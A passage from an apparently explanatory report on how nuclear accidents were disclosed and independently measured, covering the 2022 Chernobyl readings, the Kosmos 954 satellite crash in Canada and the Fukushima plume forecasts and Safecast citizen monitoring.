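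A more serious dispute arose over radiation readings at Chernobyl during Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Russian troops entered the exclusion zone on 24 February 2022, and that night and the next day automatic gauges there transmitted sharply higher dose rates, at one point reportedly about twenty times the usual level. Ukrainian officials suggested that heavy vehicles had stirred up contaminated soil. That explanation spread quickly, but *Chornobyl radiation spikes are not due to military vehicles disturbing soil* (2022) rejects it.

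A rough calculation shows that dust is a poor explanation. Each becquerel of caesium-137 per cubic metre of air adds about 0.1 nanosieverts per hour, so an increase of 10 microsieverts per hour would require 100,000 Bq per cubic metre. If the soil contained 100,000 Bq per kilogram, every cubic metre of air would have had to hold a kilogram of dust, almost as much as the air weighs. Even soil ten times as radioactive would have required 100 grams of dust per cubic metre, far more than in any dust storm.

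If the air was not that radioactive, the fault probably lay somewhere between the detectors and the public display. Military radio equipment may have disturbed the gauges or their wireless links. The security researcher Ruben Santamarta argued in 2023 that patterns in the data might instead be a sign that somebody had inserted false values. Neither explanation is generally accepted, and it is impossible to tell from the numbers alone who would have inserted false values. Air filters from the zone would be a better test, because a real cloud of that strength would have left large amounts of caesium on them, while interference or false data would have left none.

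## Kosmos 954: a reactor satellite tracked before it fell

Russia could limit what others learned about Nyonoksa because it ran most of the nearby sensors and kept the wreckage. The Soviet Union had neither advantage with Kosmos 954, a reactor-powered military satellite that fell on northern Canada on 24 January 1978. American trackers had followed its descent for weeks, and Canadian and American teams collected the debris.

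### The satellite and its reactor

Kosmos 954 was a radar ocean reconnaissance satellite, or RORSAT, which searched for ships. Radar works at night and through cloud, but it needs a lot of power, and the echo from a ship weakens with the fourth power of the distance. The satellite therefore flew low, at about 260 kilometres. At that height the air still slows a satellite, and large solar panels would have added to the drag, so a compact reactor supplied the power instead.

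In *Soviet Space Nuclear Reactor Incidents* (1992), Gary Bennett of NASA estimated the reactor's specifications from the debris and other information. He estimated that it produced about 100 kilowatts of heat, of which at most 5 became electricity, and that its core was about 24 centimetres across and 64 centimetres long. His table lists about 31 kilograms of uranium-235, with a lower range of 20 to 25 kilograms in brackets.

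Popular accounts often give about 50 kilograms. Time's *Cosmos 954*, for example, reported 110 pounds in February 1978. The figure may come from American intelligence. The day after the crash, the CIA assumed in *RORSAT Enters in Canada* (1978) that the reactor resembled Romashka, an older Soviet design with 49 kilograms of uranium-235 in graphite discs. But the debris contained a uranium metal alloy, so the assumption was wrong and the lower estimates are more credible.

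The danger came mainly from fission products, because the uranium itself was only weakly radioactive. A 100-kilowatt reactor fissions about a tenth of a gram of uranium a day. Even if this one ran from launch to re-entry, it fissioned only about 13 grams and produced at most 1.6 TBq of caesium-137, similar to the amount in the source that melted near Algeciras in 1998. The fresh debris was much more radioactive than the caesium alone because it also contained shorter-lived isotopes.

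At the end of a mission, a rocket normally lifted the reactor to a storage orbit at about 930 kilometres. The CIA's *Status of Soviet RORSAT* (1977) estimated that it would stay there for more than 500 years. In that time, the activity of the caesium-137 would fall to about a hundred-thousandth of its original level. If the boost failed, the reactor was supposed to break up in the atmosphere and scatter its fuel as fine particles. According to Bennett, the United States had relied on the same principle in the 1960s and 1970s.

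### Tracking and private talks

The Soviet Union launched Kosmos 954 on 18 September 1977. Sources disagree on when its problems began. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Operation Morning Light* describes abnormal behaviour almost from launch, while The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Cosmos 954*, an American television programme broadcast the day after the crash, said trackers had noticed the satellite losing height in early December. The CIA was already following the satellite's status, but had seen no significant change as of 28 November.

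The satellite began to tumble on 6 January 1978, according to the CIA's *Cosmos 954* (1978). A tumbling satellite cannot aim its rocket, so the Soviets could no longer boost the reactor to safety. The CIA did not know what caused the tumbling.

On 12 January Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, called in the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Brzezinski warned of a possible hazard to the public and asked for information, including how highly enriched the uranium was. Time reported that Dobrynin's reply a day or two later was "somewhat reassuring" but "not fully satisfactory". On 17 January Brzezinski asked again, particularly for an assurance that the reactor could not cause a nuclear explosion. Dobrynin insisted that the fears were unfounded.

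Power and Keeling (2018) write in *Cleaning up Cosmos* that Moscow notified Washington in December, but the reports from 1978 suggest that the Americans more likely raised the matter first. Soviet officials may still have been preparing quietly. The CIA recorded that Warsaw Pact forces held radiological exercises between 16 and 19 January, "possibly" to prepare for the re-entry.

The United States secretly told its NATO allies about Kosmos 954 on 18 January. It also informed Japan, Australia and New Zealand. It did not inform Spain or South Korea, which both later questioned the value of their ties with Washington. According to the CIA's *Reaction to the Cosmos 954 Accident* (1978), two German newspapers reported that the West German government had warned neighbouring states. Austria's chancellor acknowledged that he had known, but would not name his informant.

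The Guardian complained that the Americans had taken almost three weeks to tell other governments, according to the CIA's *COSMOS 954, Crash of a RORSAT* (1978). Counted from when the satellite began tumbling, the delay was twelve days. The American nuclear emergency team had mobilised in early January, but Canada activated its own only on 20 January, according to Lackenbauer and Dean's *Operation Morning Light*. Power and Keeling describe the Canadian team as part-time volunteers with few resources, who learned of the satellite four days before it fell.

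### What the public knew

Neither government warned the public. On The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, former National Security Council official Helmut Sonnenfeldt defended the American decision, saying an early announcement could have caused panic. Richard Pollock, who directed a consumer group on nuclear safety, thought officials had coordinated well among themselves but dealt poorly with state officials and the public. CIA analyst Gus Weiss compared predicting the public's reaction to "playing night baseball with the lights out", according to a book excerpt in Isegoria's *A sensationalized leak would disturb the public in unforeseeable ways*.

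It was also hard to know whom to warn. Trackers expected the satellite to re-enter at around 6:50 a.m. Washington time on 24 January, and it re-entered at 6:53. A satellite in low orbit travels nearly 470 kilometres a minute, so an error of about three minutes corresponds to about 1,400 kilometres along its path. A week earlier, the CIA's *Status Report on Soviet RORSAT* (1978) predicted only that it would come down on or about 23 January. This uncertainty is a reasonable argument against evacuating anyone, but a weaker one against telling local authorities what to look for.

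However, Charles Sheldon, an American expert on Soviet satellites, said that people who followed satellites already knew from unclassified information that this one was coming down. Bristow (1995), a Canadian government scientist who joined the search, remembered the approaching re-entry as front-page news. But he was writing many years later, and his account conflicts with the 1978 sources, so he may have been remembering coverage from after the crash.

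### Moscow's answers

People around Great Slave Lake saw the satellite burn across the sky before dawn. That day, TASS publicly acknowledged for the first time that the satellite had been in trouble. It described Kosmos 954 as part of a programme for the "exploration and use of outer space" and did not mention its military purpose.

Canada also questioned the Soviet ambassador in Ottawa. In its later statement of claim, reproduced in JAXA's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), Canada complained that Moscow had given it no warning. The ambassador said that parts might have fallen near the Aleutian Islands, that any contamination would be insignificant and local, and that the reactor's design ensured its complete destruction on re-entry. He offered to send specialists to help and to remove the remains. Canada declined the help and asked for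 immediate answers instead.

The Soviet Union was slow to answer. On 14 February its representative at a United Nations subcommittee confirmed where the debris had come from. A diplomatic note of 21 March described the reactor as a set of heat-producing elements with a beryllium reflector. Another note on 31 May, more than a month after the winter search had ended, gave further information that helped Canada decide what clean-up was needed.

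Moscow's explanation of the failure also changed. TASS first said the satellite had lost pressure on 6 January for unknown reasons. On 4 February the Soviet academician Leonid Sedov suggested it had collided with another object. The CIA thought this version was probably meant to save face, since it put the cause outside Soviet control, but the agency had no better explanation.

### Operation Morning Light

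The search, called Operation Morning Light after the early-morning sightings, began the same day. The debris had spread over about 124,000 square kilometres, according to the Government of Canada's *Previous nuclear incidents and accidents*. The American team brought about 120 people and its own gamma spectrometers, but the team normally worked in Nevada. At −40 °C, the cold could crack the detector crystals on the outside of its helicopters, so the Canadian military put the equipment inside Hercules transport planes.

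Bristow brought a spectrometer that the Geological Survey of Canada had built to map natural radioactivity. It weighed 600 kilograms, had twelve large detectors and recorded a spectrum every second. It had made only one test flight. To find debris, Bristow programmed it to plot a ratio that distinguished artificial from natural radiation.

Such a ratio can distinguish debris from natural ground because natural ground emits gamma rays over a wide range of energies, while most fission products emit them mainly at lower energies. Suppose that ordinary ground gives 1,000 counts in a low-energy band and 200 in a high-energy band, a ratio of 5. Rock with twice as much of the same natural radioactivity gives 2,000 and 400, so the ratio stays at 5. A piece of debris that adds 500 low-energy counts to ordinary ground raises the ratio to 7.5, so it stands out even though the total count is only 1,700,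 compared with 2,400 over the rock.

The varied geology still caused false readings on land. The method worked best over frozen lakes, where water and ice shielded the aircraft from radiation in the rock below. Canada's defence minister announced that an early American detection was either debris or "the greatest uranium mine in the world", but it turned out to be electrical interference. The Geological Survey of Canada's *Operation Morning Light (1978)* credits the Canadian spectrometer with the first real identification of debris, on the ice of Great Slave Lake.

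On 28 January, two men spending the winter in a cabin on the Thelon River accidentally found one of the larger pieces, twisted metal in a crater in the snow. They joked that it was probably a Russian satellite, then returned to their camp and heard about the search on the radio.

Canadian authorities found that all but two of the recovered fragments were radioactive, and some gave off enough radiation to kill. One fragment had Cyrillic letters on it. The most radioactive piece was a flake about the size of a five-cent coin. By October, searchers had collected more than 4,000 particles and larger pieces.

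Even so, Canada's Atomic Energy Control Board estimated that the team had recovered only about 0.1 per cent of the power source. But the U.S. Department of Energy claimed in a 2007 fact sheet that the team recovered more than 90 per cent of the reactor's radioactive material. That cannot be right for the whole reactor, because the department acknowledged in the same fact sheet that nobody could collect the microscopic fission products. The figure might refer only to the larger pieces.

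Most of the fuel probably did not reach the ground during the search. Canadian scientists estimated that about 4 kilograms, or 20 per cent, came down. *Atmospheric burnup of the cosmos-954 reactor* (Krey, Leifer and colleagues, 1979) reported that balloons sent as high as 39 kilometres found particles of enriched uranium in the polar stratosphere. Their size and concentration fitted a reactor that had partly burned up.

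Four kilograms spread over the Canadian estimate of 100,000 square kilometres averages 40 milligrams per square kilometre. The board calculated that the debris had deposited about a fourteenth as much strontium-90 and caesium-137 per unit of area as bomb fallout had deposited on Yellowknife in 1973. The average contamination was therefore small, but some fragments were still dangerous to anyone who found them.

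### The people under the path

Thousands of people, most of them Indigenous, lived, travelled and hunted in the area, though official releases and newspapers often described it as an empty wasteland. Particles fell on nine communities. Power and Keeling found that officials did not initially tell residents about the search. In Lutselk'e, a Dene community then called Snowdrift, people received no explanation until military teams in protective gear arrived.

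Those teams declared Lutselk'e clear on 30 January, using Canadian instruments that were less sensitive than some of the American ones. Crews later removed about 100 radioactive particles from the community. In Fort Smith, workers found more than 60 in a single backyard.

Language made communication harder. In Baker Lake, officials first explained the danger to English-speaking children and expected them to tell their Inuktitut-speaking parents. Local languages had no word for radiation, so translators used words such as "poison". The Atomic Energy Control Board held its first public meetings in Lutselk'e and Hay River in May, nearly four months after the crash. One person asked whether the government would have done more if the satellite had fallen in the middle of Toronto.

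Power and Keeling argue that the authorities relied on technical expertise and dismissed what northerners knew about their own land. For example, officials compared swallowing an average particle to having a bowel X-ray, but people who ate game and fish from across the area could have swallowed more than one. Power and Keeling worked mostly from government records, which contain few Indigenous voices, so they can document residents' questions better than what residents thought of the answers.

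Later measurements support the official view of the health risk. Field studies found no detectable contamination of air, drinking water, soil or food, and the particles hardly dissolved in acids similar to digestive juices. But the early false assurance in Lutselk'e gave residents good reason to doubt such findings. As late as 2012, the chief of the Deninu K'ue First Nation said that a study of cancer in Fort Resolution had not focused enough on the satellite.

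### Canada's claim

The search and clean-up cost almost 14 million Canadian dollars. In January 1979 Canada claimed $6,041,174.70 from the Soviet Union, limiting the claim to costs it considered reasonable and directly caused by the crash.

The claim rested mainly on the 1972 Liability Convention, which both countries had joined. Under Article II, a state that launches a space object is "absolutely liable" for damage it causes on the ground, so Canada had to show damage but not negligence. The debris had not injured anyone or destroyed a building, but Canada argued that radioactive debris had damaged property by making part of its territory unfit for use, and that international law obliged Canada to limit the harm by cleaning up. *Liability for Damage Caused by Space Debris* (2016) adds that Canada also relied on the international agreement on the rescue of astronauts and return of space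 objects.

Canada also argued that the satellite had violated its sovereignty simply by entering its airspace and leaving debris. *After the Fall*, an analysis in the McGill Law Journal, rejects this argument, contending that Canada could not have relied on even a plausible case under general international law because it would have been incompatible with the convention.

After three rounds of talks, the two governments reached a tentative agreement in November 1980 and signed it in Moscow on 2 April 1981, according to *Canada settles with Russia for satellite crash* (Cohen, 1981). The Soviet Union agreed to pay three million Canadian dollars, slightly less than half the claim and about a fifth of the total cost. Under the protocol, the payment was a "full and final settlement" of all matters connected with the satellite's disintegration. The protocol does not mention the convention, and the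 Soviet Union admitted neither liability nor a failure to warn Canada. The settlement therefore left open whether a state must pay for cleaning up debris that has injured nobody.

### Why disclosure came more easily

Moscow acknowledged the accident on the day the satellite fell. It took almost three days to acknowledge Chernobyl, and Russia has never acknowledged the ruthenium release of 2017. The main difference was that the United States could watch the satellite directly, instead of waiting for a plume and tracing its source from air-filter samples. It also knew whose satellite it was before anything went wrong, so the Soviet government could not realistically deny the problem when Brzezinski called in Dobrynin.

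The fall was also predictable, which gave the two governments time to talk and meant that any silence would soon end. Detection by a rival led to private talks twelve days before the crash, but public disclosure came only after people in Canada had seen the fireball. Washington had its own reasons for discretion, since both powers used reconnaissance satellites and, according to the CIA, countries on the UN's outer space committee seemed to have an informal understanding not to discuss them.

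The debris made the reactor's details hard to hide, because Canadian laboratories could test the fragments without Soviet permission. American analysts also learned about the reactor from the debris. The CIA's *Analysis of Space Reactor Debris* (1978) concluded that the Soviets had advanced well beyond their early designs and were somewhat ahead of the United States in using space reactors.

### Kosmos 1402

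On 28 December 1982, Kosmos 1402 became the next RORSAT whose reactor failed to reach its storage orbit. By then Soviet engineers had changed the design so that the satellite could eject the reactor core. Without the reactor's structure around it, the core was more likely to burn up completely. The satellite split into three parts, and the first burned up two days later. The main structure came down over the Indian Ocean on 23 January 1983, and the core followed over the South Atlantic on 7 February.

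This time Moscow told the United Nations what was happening before the core fell. Bennett's references include Soviet notices issued on 20, 21 and 27 January, in which Moscow explained that ground controllers had shut down the reactor and that the core would disperse as fine particles. On the day the core re-entered, the Soviet government reported the time to the minute and said that the core had "completely burnt up". The principles on reactors in space that the United Nations later adopted cover such warnings.

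The notices were a clear improvement on 1978, but the claim of complete burn-up was much harder to check. Moscow provided no technical documents to support it, and any surviving pieces would have sunk in the ocean. In 1978, Moscow had told Canada that the reactor was designed to be destroyed completely, but searchers then found thousands of pieces on land. Sampling the stratosphere, as the American balloons had done after Kosmos 954, was one of the few ways outsiders could still test the claim.

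## Fukushima, 2011: citizen and foreign measurements

The accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station was public from the day it began. The earthquake struck north-eastern Japan at 14:46 on 11 March 2011, the tsunami knocked out the plant's backup power, and the prime minister declared a nuclear emergency at 19:03. The next afternoon, television showed the reactor 1 building exploding.

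The Japanese government and the plant's operator, TEPCO, were slow to tell people where the plume was going, how badly the fuel was damaged and how radioactive their neighbourhoods had become. Some of that information came instead from American aircraft, foreign laboratories and Japanese volunteers. Times are in Japan Standard Time.

### Plume forecasts

Japan had a computer system, SPEEDI, for forecasting where a plume would go. It normally used data from the plant on how much radioactive material was escaping, but the link failed after the earthquake. One relay device had no backup battery because TEPCO had found in November 2010 that the connecting cable was too short and never finished connecting it. The government's Investigation Committee gives this detail in *Emergency Response Measures Primarily Implemented outside the Fukushima Dai-ichi Nuclear Power Station*, and adds that the battery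 might have lasted only about two hours.

The operators therefore ran the model every hour with an assumed release of 1 Bq per hour. Such a forecast can predict the plume's direction but not dose rates, because a larger release raises concentrations everywhere in proportion without changing the plume's path.

Until 15 March the forecasts mostly showed the plume moving out to sea. From 13:00 that day until 02:00 the next morning, they showed it moving west and north-west, over land. Minamisoma was helping residents to leave, and many went north-west to Iitate and Kawamata. The Investigation Committee concluded that people who set out from around 15:00 had probably travelled in the same direction as the plume. That evening the science ministry, MEXT, measured 330 microsieverts per hour from a car in Namie. An hour there gave a person about as much radiation as natural sources give in forty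 days.

The table shows how long this and other information took to reach the public.

| Information | Officials had it | The public got it |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly SPEEDI forecasts | from 11 March | by 3 May |
| Weather agency's forecasts for the IAEA | soon after 11 March | 5 April |
| Tellurium-132 found near the plant | 12 March | early June |
| American radiation maps | 18 March | 22 or 23 March |

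SPEEDI's first published result, on 23 March, was an estimate of children's thyroid doses based on actual measurements.

Whether officials deliberately hid the forecasts is disputed. The Japan Times' *Ministry hid data on fallout from public* (2012) quotes an internal MEXT memo of 19 March, according to which a worst-case forecast "could by no means be released to the public". The ministry called the memo inaccurate, and the Investigation Committee found that no concrete decision was made at the meeting in question. On 16 March MEXT told the Nuclear Safety Commission, an advisory body, that the commission was now in charge of SPEEDI, but the commission understood only that it could use the system.

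Confusion of this kind probably explains much of the delay in March, but not what happened in April, when officials nearly agreed to withhold all forecasts based on assumed releases, except the simple 1 Bq runs, because the forecasts might confuse people. Yukio Edano, the government's chief spokesman, overruled them on 25 April and ordered them to release everything.

The Investigation Committee thought the forecasts could have helped officials choose a direction for evacuation, but a separate commission appointed by parliament thought they had limited value for such decisions. Each hourly map covered only the next hour, and nobody knew when the next large release would come. Even so, an official who looked at the maps on the afternoon of 15 March would have had good reason not to send people north-west.

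### The word "meltdown"

On 12 March, at about 14:00, Koichiro Nakamura of the nuclear regulator, NISA, told reporters that a core meltdown seemed to be under way. The prime minister's office had not expected this, and one of its secretaries asked NISA to share its announcements in advance. NISA's director-general told his staff to also get the office's consent. Colleagues warned Nakamura to be careful, and that evening he asked to be replaced. His successors said that the core was probably damaged but that its condition was unclear.

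TEPCO was more evasive. On 14 March it told the authorities that a computer simulation showed damage to between 25 and 55 per cent of the fuel, according to IEN's *Japan lawmaker denies pressuring TEPCO not to say meltdown*. In public it spoke of "core damage" for two months. In 2016 three lawyers hired by the company found that its then president, Masataka Shimizu, had told staff to avoid the word "meltdown", according to South China Morning Post's *Ex-utility chief blamed for delayed mention of ‘meltdown’ in Fukushima incident*. TEPCO (2016) accepted the finding and apologised. Edano denied that he or the prime minister had asked for this, and a later inquiry by TEPCO and Niigata prefecture also found no such instruction from the prime minister's office.

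Inspectors found tellurium-132 a day after the tsunami, but regulators did not tell the public until June, according to Bellona. This isotope forms inside the fuel, has a half-life of about three days and escapes in quantity when the fuel overheats. Physicists at the University of Washington found it on air filters in Seattle on 17 and 18 March. Evidence of overheated fuel had therefore reached the United States months before the regulators' disclosure, although a filter could not show how much of the fuel had melted or where it had gone. In June, the Japanese government reported that fuel in three reactors had probably melted through the inner vessels, according to Claims Journal (2011).

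### The American survey flights

Japan's first attempt to measure the fallout from the air failed because the helicopter left before the monitoring staff arrived. On 12 March the military helicopter landed at a sports park in northern Japan at about 13:00 and left ten minutes later. The staff arrived by 14:30. Japan made its first successful measurement from an aircraft on 25 March, and only more than 30 kilometres from the plant.

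By then the US Department of Energy had been flying over Fukushima for more than a week. Large detectors on its aircraft measured gamma rays coming from the ground, and analysts converted the readings into dose rates one metre above it. Asahi Shimbun's *Government ignored U.S. radiation monitoring data in days after 3/11* (2012) reports that the flights of 17 to 19 March took 40 hours and covered a radius of about 45 kilometres. They found a band of contamination running north-west, with more than 125 microsieverts per hour in parts of Namie and Iitate. At that rate a person would receive 1 millisievert, the official annual limit for the public, in eight hours.

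The US embassy emailed maps to the Japanese foreign ministry on 18 and 20 March, and the ministry forwarded them to NISA and MEXT. Someone at NISA posted one on a whiteboard in the emergency centre. The group responsible for evacuation worked in the same room but never received the map, according to Asahi Shimbun's *NISA admits it was negligent, apologizes for shoddy management* (2012).

Accounts differ on what MEXT did. Itaru Watanabe, a senior official there, told Asahi Shimbun that the ministry should have passed the data to the Nuclear Safety Commission, and that it had not known how accurate they were. But the Investigation Committee found that on 20 March MEXT had compared the maps with Japanese readings and seen the same pattern. The next day MEXT asked the foreign ministry to send the maps to the commission. It also asked the United States to publish them, since the Americans had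 reportedly wanted them kept private. Either way, nobody appears to have used the maps to evacuate people.

Tokushi Shibata, an expert in radiation management, said that prompt publication of the maps could have stopped residents from fleeing in the wrong direction. This can be true only of people who left after the American flights began on 17 March. The main plume passed over the north-west on 15 March, and only the SPEEDI forecasts could have helped people who left that afternoon. The maps could have helped those who stayed in Iitate or had taken refuge there. The government designated further areas for evacuation on 22 April, five weeks after the first map arrived.

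The two countries flew joint surveys from April, and MEXT (2011) published results for the area within 80 kilometres of the plant.

### The plume abroad and the size of the release

The CTBTO's nearest station, at Takasaki, is about 200 kilometres from the plant and detected radioactive material on 12 March. The plume later contaminated the station, which made its readings harder to interpret. The CTBTO's station in Kamchatka detected the material on 14 March, and its station in California did about two days later. Within about two weeks, stations across the northern hemisphere had detected traces.

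Austria's weather service, ZAMG, used the CTBTO's data to estimate in late March that in the first few days the plant had released about 20 per cent as much iodine-131 as Chernobyl and 20 to 60 per cent as much caesium-137. In April NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission published lower estimates for caesium. A Norwegian-led team under Andreas Stohl then applied inverse modelling to measurements from Japan and abroad. The UN committee UNSCEAR later reviewed the published estimates and gave a range. The table shows releases in petabecquerels (PBq). ZAMG's percentages are based on Chernobyl totals of 1,760 PBq of iodine and 85 PBq of caesium.

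| Estimate | Iodine-131 | Caesium-137 |
|---|---|---|
| ZAMG, March 2011 | about 350 | 17–51 |
| NISA, April 2011 | 130 | 6.1 |
| Nuclear Safety Commission, April 2011 | 150 | 12 |
| Stohl and colleagues, 2012 | not estimated | 37 (20–53) |
| UNSCEAR's range | 100–500 | 6–20 |

ZAMG's iodine figure was within the range that UNSCEAR later accepted, which is impressive for a calculation made within two weeks from a few distant stations. By UNSCEAR's range, its caesium estimate was mostly too high, as was Stohl's much more elaborate one. NISA's first caesium figure was at the bottom of the range. Foreign stations had one advantage, because the wind carried most of the material over the Pacific, where Japanese monitors on land could not measure it. But a small error in estimating how much material the rain had washed out over the ocean would have changed the estimated release considerably.

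These estimates could correct the official account of how large the accident was, but a family in Fukushima City could not use them to judge whether its own street was safe.

### How Safecast worked

According to The Japan Times (2018), Safecast began by trying to collect existing readings on one website but found too few. The volunteers had only a handful of Geiger counters, so they lent them to people travelling to Fukushima and asked them to photograph each reading with a phone, which also recorded the location. They then built their first mobile detectors in six days, according to Makery's *Safecast’s DIY Geiger counter for Fukushima* (2014).

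Measurements taken on drives around Fukushima showed that radiation could differ sharply from one street to the next, so the official city averages were a poor guide to the level at any particular home. Pieter Franken, one of Safecast's founders, told PRI, "I'm not safe until I know my street is safe" (*Japanese citizen radiation tracking program goes big time, spawns US branch*, 2013).

The most widely used Safecast detector, the bGeigie Nano, dates from late 2012. It comes as a kit and combines a flat "pancake" Geiger tube with a GPS receiver and a memory card. A volunteer hangs it outside a car window, and it records the count, time and position every five seconds. Anyone may copy or alter the designs and download the data. According to Brown's *What is SAFECAST*, post office staff in Fukushima carried the detectors on their delivery vehicles, which gave local governments a free, detailed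 survey.

After a drive, the volunteer uploads the file. *Anomaly detection for volunteered geographic information* (Xin, 2021) lists the automatic checks. An upload passes if it has no zero readings, no readings above 120 counts per minute (except on flights, where cosmic rays are stronger) and a good enough GPS signal. The device must also have more than ten previously approved uploads and no rejections in the past year. A moderator examines any upload that fails a check. By August 2020, the database held more than 150 million readings.

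### From counts to dose rate

Safecast converts counts per minute (cpm) to a dose rate by dividing by 334:

dose rate in µSv per hour = cpm / 334.

At 334 counts per minute (cpm) for each microsievert per hour, a reading of 1,002 cpm means about 3 microsieverts per hour. The makers obtained this factor with caesium-137, and it does not hold for every isotope. A Geiger tube produces one pulse for each ray it detects, whatever the ray's energy, but the dose depends on the energy. If a tube detected 662 keV and 331 keV gamma rays equally well, and 334 cpm at 662 keV meant 1 microsievert per hour, then 334 cpm at 331 keV would mean only about half as much. Real tubes are also more sensitive to some energies than to others, so the factor for each isotope has to come from a test.

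Beta radiation causes a larger error, because the pancake tube can detect it but most beta particles from the ground don't get far into the body. Close to a patch of strontium-90, which emits almost only beta radiation, the formula could give a high whole-body dose rate when the real one was small.

The fallout from Fukushima happened to suit the formula well. The readings that Xin studied begin on 23 April 2011, when only about a fortieth of the iodine-131 was left. Most of the remaining radiation came from caesium-137 and caesium-134, whose gamma rays have similar energies. Safecast claims an accuracy of ±15 per cent or better for caesium-137.

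Random variation matters more than this when a car is moving. At 0.1 microsieverts per hour, an ordinary natural level, the tube registers an average of 2.8 counts in five seconds, with a typical fluctuation of √2.8, or 1.7, so a single reading is nearly worthless. Adding up a whole minute of counts reduces the fluctuation to about 17 per cent, but a car at 40 kilometres an hour covers 670 metres in that time. The method works best where contamination is serious, because at 3 microsieverts per hour the tube registers 84 counts in five seconds, with a fluctuation of 11 per cent, while the car covers only 56 metres.

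### Comparisons with official surveys

Two studies compared Safecast with aerial surveys. *Validating Safecast data* (Coletti, Hultquist and colleagues, 2017) used American data from the same period and found a high correlation, with the American values generally higher. *Citizen monitoring during hazards* (Hultquist and Cervone, 2018) used the joint American and Japanese surveys. It also found similar patterns and significant correlations, after converting the units, allowing for natural radiation and the decay of caesium, and comparing only areas that both data sets covered. The second study is not a fully independent check, since Hultquist and Cervone had both worked on the first.

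Coletti and colleagues concluded that the high correlation alone made Safecast a viable source for detecting and monitoring fallout. That is reasonable for finding the most contaminated places. But correlation does not show whether the readings are accurate, because a detector that always showed half the true value would correlate perfectly with a correct one.

*The Assessment of the Crowdsourced Radiation Data to Provide Radiological Information* (Nursal, 2017) tested the scale of Safecast's readings against KURAMA, an official system that also measures from cars but uses scintillation detectors, in which radiation causes flashes of light. Nursal divided Fukushima Prefecture into 100-metre squares, averaged each system's readings within each square, and fitted a straight line for each of seven KURAMA surveys. A slope of 1 would mean Safecast's values rose as fast as KURAMA's. The last two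 columns of the table give the fall in dose rates since the first survey.

| Survey | Slope | Fall, KURAMA | Fall, Safecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2011 | 0.65 | – | – |
| December 2011 | 0.56 | 32% | 41% |
| March 2012 | 0.51 | 32% | 51% |
| August–October 2012 | 0.70 | 45% | 46% |
| November–December 2012 | 0.38 | 62% | 65% |
| June–August 2013 | 0.68 | 69% | 64% |
| November–December 2013 | 0.48 | 71% | 73% |

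Nursal summarises the slopes by saying that citizen readings were 30 to 60 per cent lower. This holds only for fairly contaminated places, because the fitted lines had positive intercepts of 0.06 to 0.17 microsieverts per hour. The Geiger tube also counts cosmic rays, which may explain the intercepts. With a slope of 0.65 and an intercept of 0.1, Safecast would read higher than KURAMA below about 0.29 microsieverts per hour and lower above it. Where KURAMA showed 3.8, the level that Japan equated with its evacuation criterion of 20 millisieverts a year, Safecast would show about 2.6, and a resident who relied on it could wrongly conclude that the area was below the criterion.

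Nursal suspects that the car's body and the detector's steel back shielded the tube from some of the radiation. Snow on the ground may explain why the slopes were lower in winter, because KURAMA's data included a correction for it and Safecast's did not. Part of the gap may also come from the comparison itself, because the two systems' cars took different routes through the same square, sometimes weeks apart, and such random differences flatten a fitted line even when both instruments are accurate.

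The two systems agree much better on change over time. From June 2011 to late 2013, KURAMA readings fell by 71 per cent and Safecast readings by 73 per cent. A constant error in the detector cancels out in such a comparison.

### Filtering bad readings

Xin looked for a way to catch errors without an official survey to compare against. Her method groups readings from the same 100-metre square and roughly the same weeks, then counts how many volunteers support each range of values. For example, volunteer A might record 0.20 to 0.40 microsieverts per hour, B 0.25 to 0.45 and C 0.30 to 0.60. If the method requires three volunteers, it keeps only the readings between 0.30 and 0.40, the range all three share. One person with a faulty detector cannot outweigh the others by uploading thousands of readings, as can happen with ordinary statistical filters.

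The test used more than 57 million readings taken in Japan from 2011 to 2016. The filter brought the data slightly closer to KURAMA with a threshold of three volunteers, a gain Xin calls marginal, and made the data worse with a threshold of two. She also tried the filter on 60 uploads that moderators had rejected for abnormally high values. Only two of these had readings from other volunteers nearby, and the filter flagged both, but two cases are too few to show much.

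The 58 untested uploads point to a bigger problem, which is that squares with three or more volunteers are mostly in towns with low radiation, where errors matter least. After a new accident, the first person to drive into a contaminated valley would have nobody to confirm the reading. The 120 cpm rule would also send the upload to a moderator, since 120 cpm corresponds to only 0.36 microsieverts per hour. That precaution is sensible on a normal day, but in an emergency it could create a queue when people needed the data.

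### Why experts hesitated

*Residents Rallied to Measure Radiation After Fukushima* (Van Oudheusden, 2020) reports that nuclear researchers have often been reluctant to use these measurements. Some of their reasons are good. Volunteers assemble the detectors with varying skill, may mount them badly, and choose their own routes. Nursal found that both Safecast and KURAMA had few readings from forests, which cover much of the contaminated land.

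Safecast's defenders can point to the strong correlations and to its open data, which critics can check for errors themselves. Official data contain errors too. MEXT published the wrong location for its reading of 330 microsieverts per hour and corrected it only in February 2012. Brown, Safecast's lead researcher, says that specialists on both sides of the nuclear power debate found the group credible. *Safecast or the Production of Collective Intelligence on Radiation Risks after 3.11* notes that the group's members have also called their data "politically neutral".

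The studies support treating the map as good evidence of which streets have higher radiation and whether levels are falling. Anyone who needs an absolute dose, for instance to decide whether a family may return home, should first correct the readings or check them with a calibrated instrument.

### What volunteer networks can detect

In 2025 and 2026 such networks do mostly routine work. Volunteers upload readings, and open maps show the normal level in each place, so anyone could recognise a later rise. The networks would be most useful after a release that left a lot of radioactivity close to where people live.

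These counters cannot detect traces of a distant release, such as the ruthenium cloud over Europe in 2017, which only the large air samplers could have detected. The highest concentration of ruthenium in Europe that year was 176 mBq per cubic metre. Even if ruthenium gave as much gamma dose as caesium, this would have added less than a hundredth of a count per minute to the normal 33. Beta particles from the air might have added a little more, but still far less than the ordinary fluctuation of about six counts.

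Flying the detectors on aircraft does not solve the problem either. Nursal flew a bGeigie on a drone 40 metres above a contaminated forest in Iitate, and its readings had no clear relation to those on the ground. The tube counted so slowly that each reading still reflected places the drone had already passed.

Volunteers' detectors would have been more useful at Severodvinsk in August 2019. One official gauge there peaked at 2 microsieverts per hour, which a bGeigie would have recorded as nearly 670 cpm instead of the usual 37. A few independent copies of that record would have survived when the city deleted its notice. But a Geiger tube cannot identify isotopes, so the volunteers could not have found the barium-139 that proved a chain reaction had occurred.

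## Duties to notify other states, and their gaps

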